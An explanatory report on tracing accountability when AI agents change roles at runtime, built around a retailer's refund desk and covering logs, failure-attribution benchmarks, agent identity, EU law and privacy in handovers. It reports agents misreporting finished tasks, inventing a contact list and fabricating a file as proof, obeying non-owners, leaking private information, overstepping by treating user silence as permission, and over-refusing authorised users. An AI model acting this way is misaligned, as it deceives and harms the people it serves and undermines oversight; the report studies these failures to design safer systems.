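If a refund is wrong, the retailer has to find out which agent caused it and which person or organisation is accountable. The cause can be much harder to prove if the agent has since changed role. Even with a good record, one of the best current methods finds the step that went wrong in only about half of the failed runs on a standard benchmark. Accountability for the refund depends on ownership, contracts and law, and an organisation can settle much of that before any agent starts work.

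The retailer is the principal of every agent at its desk, so it is accountable to its customers even if nobody can tell which agent made a payment. But if an agent works for two companies, investigators may identify the agent and still not know which company is accountable for what it did.

### What the log has to contain

Suppose the refund desk's log contains the entry "10:05, reviewer approved refund, $540". If the desk had one permanent reviewer, this entry would identify the agent. At the flexible desk, three instances had the reviewer role at 10:05, and one of them, agent 17, had proposed this refund at 9:50.

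| Possible approver | How it became a reviewer | What its approval would mean |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agent 4 | Had the role since 9:00 | Two separate agents made the decision |
| Agent 17 | Changed from refund agent at 10:00 | One agent approved its own proposal |
| Agent 23 | Agent 17 started it at 9:55 | The proposer wrote the reviewer's instructions |

Depending on the case, the retailer might have to improve the reviewers' instructions, change the rules for switching roles, or stop refund agents from starting reviewers. Checking the agents' roles later won't show which case it was, because by noon agent 17 may be doing intake and agent 23 may no longer exist.

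An adequate entry would contain at least the following:

| Field | Example |
| :- | :- |
| Instance | Agent 17, with an identifier that the harness never reuses |
| Role at the time | Reviewer, since 10:00 |
| Permission used | Approve refunds above $200 |
| Who granted it | The harness, at the orchestrator's request, under the operations manager's staffing rule |
| Time | 10:05:12 |
| Action | Approved $540, which agent 17 proposed at 9:50 |
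| Principal | The retailer |

The harness, not the agent, should write these entries. It should also log each role change and each grant or withdrawal of permission, so an investigator can tell which agent had which role at any moment.

A list of actions still omits what each agent had read before it acted. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how much this omission matters. They collected 220 failed runs with full records, had experts mark the responsible agent and step, and asked a language model to find both. Then they removed parts of the record and asked again.

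| Record given to the model | Right agent | Right step |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Complete | 62% | 28% |
| Without the description of the task and team | 55% | 21% |
| Without what each agent had read | 54% | 18% |
| Without either | 51% | 16% |

The description of the team includes each agent's prompt and tools, which change when the agent's role or permissions change. The log needs only one copy of this description per run if the prompts and tools stay fixed, but a new copy each time they change.

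### Finding the step that caused the failure

An error can pass through several agents before anyone notices it, and Qi and colleagues point out that its origin becomes harder to see as runs get longer. Researchers have used the Who&When benchmark since 2025 to measure how well language models trace such errors. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the benchmark as 184 failed runs by two agent systems, both using GPT-4o. Each run has a label for its decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the original 2025 results that Chen and colleagues cite, models identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of runs and the right step in about 13%.

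Scores are now much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3% for identifying the agent at fault and 52.7% for identifying the step. In this method, a model maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, lists the suspicious steps, and traces whether later steps adopted or corrected each mistake. In one run, a browsing agent found the right table of film rankings, but a second agent overlooked a film in it, so the team's final count was one short. The method correctly identified the second agent's step as the source of the error, although the error only became visible later.

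Other benchmarks are harder. The table gives the highest score for each measure in the named source.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step | Source |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Who&When | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 220, with full records | 66.7% | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| LongRCA | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | 54.2% | 23.6% | Luo and colleagues |

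The LongRCA scores come from Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*. Length is probably one reason they are low, but another is that the models saw the correct answers to the tasks on Who&When and not on LongRCA. The TraceElephant scores come from a method that re-ran the system from suspected steps to see whether a change would have helped. The retailer could do this in a test copy of its desk, but not with real payments.

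TraceElephant also offers the closest comparison between changing and fixed teams. It includes Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, and Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and a fixed set of specialists. The best method found the right step in 32.9% of Captain-Agent's failures and 33.0% of Magentic-One's, and its scores for finding the right agent were just as close. So assembling a team at runtime may not make failures harder to trace when the record is complete. But Captain-Agent's runs were shorter, which may have made its failures easier to trace, and Chen and colleagues did not test agents that swap roles partway through a run.

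Early mistakes can be especially hard to trace. When the decisive step was in the first third of a Magentic-One run, the model found it 8% of the time, compared with 52% when it was in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early errors, such as giving a subtask to the wrong agent, often go unnoticed until later work fails. A bad role assignment at the refund desk could stay hidden in the same way.

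### Why some high scores mislead

Some methods score above 80% on the benchmark Who&When Pro, but its failures are artificial. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the cause certain, but it can leave clues that real failures lack. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program that found the right step for 88.5% of the inserted errors, but for 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

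In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that a simple classifier that looked at each step's reasoning separately could find 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. It never compared steps, so it could not have checked whether a step contradicted earlier work. In one of those systems, the written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

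These tools are more useful for narrowing a search than for assigning blame. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, the first choice of Duan and colleagues' method was right 37.5% of the time, but the faulty step was among its top three choices 77.8% of the time. A person at the refund desk could check three steps quickly. Suspending an agent or billing a supplier based on the first choice alone would usually be a mistake.

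### Failures without a single cause

Experts may also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently examined 289 runs and disagreed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one analyst might expect a team of agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The paper argues that models look worse than they are when a benchmark accepts only one answer. Chen and colleagues' experts agreed fairly well before discussing their answers, perhaps because they had a stricter definition to apply.

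The choice of definition can change who gets the blame. Suppose the intake agent again records a customer's false claim of a manager's approval as fact, this time for a $340 refund, and the reviewer approves the payment without checking. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the intake agent's, because it came first and correcting it would have prevented the payment. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point when failure became inevitable. They would blame the reviewer, because its job was to catch such mistakes. Their definition depends on each agent's role at the time, so an investigator can't apply it if the log leaves roles out.

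*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps might have prevented a run from failing, and that benchmarks use the earliest such step by convention. In other runs, no single correction would have been enough. For example, when three refund agents each pay $180 for the damaged lamps, cancelling any one payment still leaves $360 paid without a review.

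In such cases, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, but here all three payments tie. The more useful explanation is that the harness doesn't add up payments on the same claim. People made that design decision before the run, so a method that can only choose among the agents' steps can't find it.

### Linking each agent to an owner

An agent can't pay compensation, so a person or organisation has to be accountable for what it does. Shared credentials make it harder to establish which one. If all 40 agents at the refund desk use the same key for the payment service, the service's records show the same account for every refund. The harness may record which agent made each request, but if someone copies the key and bypasses the harness, neither record shows who issued the refund. Giving each agent its own credentials solves part of this problem and lets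 the retailer cut off one agent without stopping the other 39.

When an agent serves several principals, its name alone doesn't identify which one it was acting for. Suppose the retailer shares its returns desk with a furniture seller. Agent 17 requests a payment on the retailer's behalf at 10:59, the orchestrator moves the agent to the seller's queue at 11:00, and the payment goes through at 11:01. If the software looks up the agent's principal when the payment goes through, it will charge the seller for the retailer's payment. The harness should instead attach the principal to the request when the agent makes it, and keep it attached if the agent delegates the task.

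OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, can record part of this chain. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, a service can't tell an agent from the user it acts for. With delegation, the credential names both and can also list earlier agents in the chain. Those earlier agents are listed only as a record, because the standard requires services to ignore them when deciding whether to allow access.

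Standards specific to AI agents are at an early stage. NIST published a draft concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026. According to *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026), NIST treats identity, authorisation, auditing and non-repudiation as current needs. Non-repudiation means having evidence that stops a party from denying what it did.

Reid and colleagues also list the lack of agent identity standards among the gaps that limit other controls. How much this gap matters depends on who governs the agents. A company that runs all the agents can keep its own register of owners, but companies that share a platform have to agree on one. On the open internet, an agent may meet others whose owners it can't identify, and no central authority can require registration.

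### Why two-agent approval spreads responsibility

The two-agent rule for large refunds deliberately divides a decision, which also divides responsibility for it. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) studies this mathematically. It defines a participant as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that participant could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if at least two participants are responsible for the same outcome. Diffusion in this sense is a property of the decision procedure, unlike the passive behaviour that Srinivasan and colleagues observed in teams of coding agents.

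For a $340 refund, the definition gives these results:

| What happened | Is the refund agent responsible? | Is the reviewer responsible? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The refund agent proposed it and the reviewer approved it | Yes | Yes |
| The refund agent proposed it and the reviewer rejected it | No | Yes |
| The refund agent didn't propose it | No | No |

Either agent could have stopped the payment in the first case, so both are responsible for it. In the last case, a customer may lose a refund they were owed, and neither agent would be responsible, because the refund agent couldn't have guaranteed approval and the reviewer never received the case.

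Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure with two participants can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them is a "dictator", able to secure any of the possible outcomes alone. The retailer's rule exists to prevent any agent from having that power, so it can't both require two agents' consent and make only one agent responsible for each outcome.

With more participants, a procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path to a decision includes a point where one participant alone can choose any outcome. A system in which an orchestrator sends each case to one of two agents, and that agent decides by itself, would meet this condition. Only the chosen agent would be responsible for the result. Responsibility can therefore remain clear when different agents are chosen for different cases, provided the log shows which agent had each case. But the orchestrator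 would not be responsible even if it knowingly chose an unreliable agent, because it couldn't have guaranteed either outcome.

The theorems assume that participants act one after another and know every earlier action, but agents at the refund desk often work at the same time and don't see each other's full contexts. The definition also measures power rather than fault, so a reviewer that approved a refund because of a convincing false document still counts as responsible. The retailer probably only needs to accept that two agents share responsibility and name one manager who answers for both.

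### A changing team with a fixed record

Zhu proposes letting teams change from task to task while the rules for recording their work stay fixed. Agents have almost no permissions between tasks. For each task, the harness issues a lease that specifies the agent, what it may use and decide, its budget, when its permissions expire, and how to cancel them. An action takes effect only if it meets four conditions:

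valid action = correct format ∧ active lease ∧ permitted by the lease ∧ task in the right state

Software outside the model then adds the action to a log that no agent can edit. The lease ends with the task, but the log still links the action to the agent, the lease and the version of the rules in force at the time. An investigator at the refund desk could see that agent 17 proposed the $540 refund under one lease and approved it under another.

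Zhu's design would also try to prevent this. It divides agents into operators that do the work, reviewers that approve it, and supervisors that can inspect or halt it but not change it. Each agent's specification ties it to one of these groups. A refund agent could switch to tracing parcels, but the harness would start a separate agent to review refunds. The retailer would lose some flexibility, since idle refund agents couldn't help with a backlog of approvals.

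There is little direct evidence for the proposal. Zhu built a prototype and ran small tests, which suggest that the design can be built, but the paper gives no measured results and makes no broad claim about performance. Chen and colleagues' results support keeping detailed records, though they don't test Zhu's fixed groups or leases. They also point to a possible weakness in Zhu's log, which stores hashes of what an agent read. These short codes can show whether a file has changed but can't restore it. The working files are disposable, so the retailer would have to keep copies if it wanted investigators to see what each agent had read.

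Zhu acknowledges that the design fails if a shared credential lets an agent bypass the harness, and suggests measuring the proportion of important actions that have a valid lease and supporting evidence. The retailer would need an outside source for the total number of these actions. If its bank statement shows 1,000 refunds and the log accounts for 970, the proportion is 97%, and investigators can't trace the other 30 to any agent.

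### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that provide and deploy AI systems, not on the agents. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop them. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

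These duties don't apply yet. An amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

A team that assesses people's credit would count as high-risk under the Act, but a refund desk probably would not. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require a log of which agent instance had which role, so a company might satisfy the logging rules and still be unable to trace a decision to one agent. Assigning roles at runtime could also change a company's legal position, because a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If an orchestrator gave refund agents the job of deciding which customers may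 pay by instalments, the retailer might have to consider whether it had taken on those duties, even though no manager had approved the change.

No EU liability law deals specifically with chains of agents, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that a product was defective if the company doesn't comply, so poor logs could hurt its defence. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, so a dispute over a wrong refund would usually fall under contract law or other national rules.

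In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after a customer relied on wrong information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but on the same reasoning a retailer couldn't avoid a customer's claim by showing that its agent had since changed role. If another company had supplied the agent, the retailer might recover its loss under their contract, but it would need records proving which agent had acted.

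## What goes wrong for the people who use such systems?

People had trouble with agents that shifted control at runtime well before language models. Around 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California used an office assistant system, Electric Elves, that gave each person a software agent named Friday. The agents moved meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers for research talks, and each had to judge when to act for its user and when to ask. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the mistakes the agents made and the remedy the researchers built. The power to decide moved back and forth between user and agent, so the case is more relevant to authority than to roles.

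### Electric Elves

In the first version, each agent learned from its user's past choices. It built one set of rules for what to do and another for whether to do it alone or ask. An agent whose rules told it to ask would wait indefinitely, while other people sat in the meeting room with no word from their colleague. The developers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which the agent decided by itself. This helped, but once the system ran around the clock, the agents made some serious mistakes:

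- One cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when Pynadath's time to answer ran out.
- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- One volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe didn't want to give.

When the agents cancelled the research meeting and volunteered Tambe, they treated the user's silence as permission to decide. But the user might not have seen the question, and the agents couldn't tell whether anyone had read their e-mails.

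The remedy was to plan a whole sequence of steps in advance. Some steps give the decision to the user or the agent, usually for a limited time. Others change the arrangement with the rest of the team, for example by postponing the meeting. A decision at time *t* is worth

EQ(*t*) − W(*t*)

where EQ is the expected quality of the decision, which depends on who makes it, and W is what the delay costs the team. The agent weights these values by the chance of getting an answer at each moment, subtracts the cost of any postponement, and follows the sequence with the highest total.

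Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 4. The user has an even chance of answering within five minutes, and otherwise answers so late that the delay does 14 points of harm to colleagues. Postponing the meeting once does 1 point of harm and gives the user a further 60% chance of answering in time.

| Plan | Expected value |
| :- | :- |
| The agent decides at once | 4 |
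| Ask the user and wait | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 14) = 3 |
| Ask for five minutes, then the agent decides | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| Ask, postpone, ask again, then the agent decides | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3) = 8.3 |

If the penalty for postponing were more than 3.6 points, letting the agent decide after five minutes would be better. Planning ahead also discourages 50 short delays, because the agent adds up the penalties for all of them before it starts.

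Scerri and colleagues report that the new version made thousands of consistently sensible decisions over several months. But they built the system and were among its users, so this is weak evidence of how other people would have fared. Users also wanted more control, and the developers let them forbid particular actions or require the agent to hand over certain decisions.

Scheduling meetings is still hard for agents. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models as assistants to several people at once. The best at scheduling, GLM-5.3, arranged a valid meeting in 80.1% of cases. In the rest, it reached no agreement, chose a time somebody had ruled out, or assumed somebody was free.

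### Details lost at a handover

Reid and colleagues give an invented example of a user's request going wrong between two agents. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that doesn't mention the departure city or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport.

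In their improved version, the chatbot fills in a form with fields for the airport and cabin class. The booking agent finds these fields empty, so it has the chatbot ask the contractor. Reid and colleagues call this a structured handoff. The example explains the idea but doesn't show how well it works.

An agent can also pass on a detail that was never true. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In 2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one.

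A handover can also keep the facts but drop the user's conditions on them. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 workplace scenarios in which one agent had to summarise a conversation for another. Each conversation included facts that the second agent needed, private information, and limits on how that information could be used, such as "for the coordinator only". A language model scored how well the summaries preserved the facts and the limits, from 0 (lost) to 1 (fully preserved).

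| Model | Limits: ordinary handover | Limits: 25 words | Facts: ordinary handover | Facts: 25 words |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Twenty-five words is very little space, and GPT-5-mini still scored 0.92 for the limits when it had 40. But the pattern matters at a busy refund desk, where a customer might write that the faulty kettle was a surprise present, so nobody should send a letter to the home address. A short handover is likely to keep the address and may lose the request not to use it.

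The wording of the limit also matters. In 48 tests with GPT-5-mini, the receiving agent disclosed the private information 44 times when the handover contained no limit and 35 times when it said "use discretion". The number fell to 6 with "please consider not disclosing" and to 2 with a direct order not to disclose.

### One person's information in another person's answer

An agent that serves several people can reveal one person's information to another without any handover. Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate of roughly 40% for meeting summaries. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which used 20 invented meeting transcripts. In each, three people discussed a secret about a fourth, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and made clear that this person shouldn't find out. The fourth person then joined the meeting. Afterwards,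 a model wrote a summary for everyone who had attended.

GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%, although both had instructions to protect privacy. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't lower its rate, which was then 40%. The test was small and used 2023 models.

Newer models still leak private information. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) gave models private notes about one employee and had them answer a question on that employee's behalf in a group chat. Over 562 synthetic workplace conversations, GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 49% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. With strict privacy instructions, both rates fell to about 9%, but the share of useful answers also fell, from 82% to 66% for GPT-5.5 and from 75% to 66% for Gemini. The leak rates without those instructions were high partly because the employee had stated no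 preferences and any disclosure of private information counted as a leak.

Audience size also made a difference. In a separate comparison, where the models received a note about what to keep private, GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 14% of its answers to one person and 27% of its answers to a group.

A model can protect privacy by refusing too much, which harms users entitled to an answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, a model guarded confidential records that only some users were allowed to see. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorised users. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness, so the trade-off isn't the same for every model.

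None of these experiments changed an agent's role, but they suggest a risk when an agent moves from one customer's case to another and keeps its context, because it then holds both customers' information. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and principal. They also describe giving agents placeholders instead of real data. An agent at the refund desk would write "[customer address]", and a trusted program would insert the address only after checking that the recipient may see it.

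### Obeying someone other than the owner

An agent may also act against its user because somebody else asked it to. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had e-mail accounts, chat channels and wide control over their own machines. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. The agents still carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, and disclosed private e-mails in response to some of them. They tended to refuse only requests that looked openly suspicious.

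Some agents also reported that they had finished a task when the system showed that they hadn't. A user could therefore believe that an agent had deleted confidential information that was still there.

Shapira and colleagues invited participants to break the system, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how often. The agents also resisted some of the attacks. The experiment doesn't show that changing roles makes matters worse, but a role change plausibly could. If an agent moves from the retailer's queue to the furniture seller's, the people entitled to instruct it change, but the model's context may still contain the retailer's instructions. The harness would have to check each requester against the agent's current principal, because the model can't be relied on to do it.

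### What users know and what they have agreed to

A customer at the flexible refund desk sees a series of messages, which may come from one agent switching among three roles or from three agents with the same role. The customer can't tell which agent can pay, which can read the order history, or whom to complain to about a refusal.

Nobody seems to have measured how well users understand teams of agents whose roles change. Experiments on permission requests have tested whether people can judge single actions, which they often do badly. Yang and colleagues recruited people online to rate 60 of their test cases, with three people per case, and the average rating for plausibility was 4.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. This supports the realism of the tests, but the raters weren't using an assistant and weren't asked which agent was acting or what it was allowed to do. Wang and colleagues used only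 simulated audiences and say that user studies are still needed.

When agents change roles, it can be unclear what users have consented to. Suppose a customer tells an intake agent about an illness to explain why a return is late. The customer may not have agreed to let that agent use the information in another role, or to let another agent have it.

Ruzzetti and colleagues base their tests on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the setting, the people involved and their relationships. Wang and colleagues use a related theory in which people share private information with particular others on particular conditions. Both imply that consent belongs to a purpose and an audience rather than to a piece of software. Applied to the refund desk, this gives the following answers:

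| What changes | Does the consent still apply? |
| :- | :- |
| A new intake agent takes over the same case | Probably, because the purpose and audience are the same |
| The intake agent becomes the refund agent on the case | Yes, if the illness matters to the refund decision |
| The agent starts choosing which customers get special offers | No, because the purpose is new |
| The agent moves to the furniture seller's queue | No, because another company would benefit from the information |

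The same agent can therefore need new consent while a different agent doesn't, which is awkward for a harness that records consent under an agent's name. Changing the agent's permissions isn't enough, because information about the illness stays in its context. When the purpose or the company changes, the harness should start a new agent with an empty context and pass on only what the customer has agreed to share.

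### Are fixed roles easier for users?

The original refund desk is easy to explain because the retailer could list its three agents and what each may do on its website, and the list would stay accurate all day.

Fixed roles can also limit what each agent sees. *1-2-3 Check* (2025) divides the work of summarizing the same kind of meeting among three agents, so that the agent that writes the summary can work from public information alone. This reduces the risk of a leak, but the writer may lack context it needs for a faithful summary.

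Wang and colleagues found some support for dividing the work. A single GPT-5-mini agent leaked information in 20 of 48 tests when it saw all the information and the limits on its use, but in only 2 when it received a handover with an explicit limit. But a stronger model with the full conversation leaked only once in 48 tests, so the benefit of splitting the task may depend on the model.

A customer service system with fixed agent roles fails customers whose requests fit none of those roles. Suppose a customer's kettle burned their kitchen worktop, and they want a refund, payment for the damage and a warning to other buyers. The intake agent can record the case as a refund, but no role covers the other two requests. A system that can add roles at runtime could start an agent for each request, but the customer might then deal with three agents and not know which one was responsible for what.

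The retailer could combine the two by having one agent stay in contact with the customer while the agents behind it change roles, as the manager agent does in OpenAI's guide. The contact agent would need only enough access to report progress, and any request that no agent could handle would go to a person.

### Labels, notices and forms

A customer who sees the label "refund agent" learns the agent's role but not its permissions. The label would be more useful if it listed those permissions, for example "can pay up to $200 and read your order history". The harness should generate the label from its own records, since an agent could state the wrong role and an impostor could copy a display name.

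A label also needs to change when the agent's role does, and the customer may not notice. The retailer could send a notice of every change, but the customer would soon get too many. If four agents work on a case and each changes role once, the customer would get eight notices, four for the agents' arrivals and four for the role changes. Each of Electric Elves' 50 postponements followed a learned rule, but together they were a nuisance, and frequent notices could become one too.

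It would be better to notify customers only when a change affects something they agreed to, such as which company has their information or why. If a customer doesn't answer, the old limits should stay in place, because treating silence as agreement would repeat the mistake that cancelled the research meeting.

Structured handover forms have the most evidence behind them, though none of it comes from real users. Wang and colleagues added a field to each private fact that listed who was allowed to receive it. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek then leaked in none of 48 tests each, and Qwen leaked in 4. Telling agents to preserve the limits in ordinary text worked much less well, with GPT-5-mini leaking in 58 of 288 tests and DeepSeek in 42.

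The form works only if its contents are right. The researchers filled in the permitted audiences from their answer key, which no working system would have. When they made 5% of the entries wrong, the two main models leaked in 2 or 3 of 48 tests. When they made 30% wrong, the models leaked in 11 to 15. When they reversed the entries, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 tests, about as often as with no limits.

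The field is harder to fill in when agents change roles. If access is limited to "reviewers only", an agent that becomes a reviewer gains access, which may be what the customer expects. If access is given to agent 17, that agent keeps it in whatever role it takes next. When agents make up their own roles, as in Dochkina's experiments, no list written beforehand can cover them all. The safest rule is to refuse access to any role that isn't on the form.

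In the travel example, the form helps because the booking agent stops when the departure airport is missing. The chatbot could defeat this by guessing "head office" and filling in the field. The form can expose such guesses by recording whether each value came from the user, a company record or an agent's inference. The harness could then require the user to confirm any inferred value before an agent spends money.

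The complaint form should include a case number and the name of the manager responsible for the desk, and the customer should receive both in the first message. An agent's name is of little use in a complaint once the agent's role has changed.
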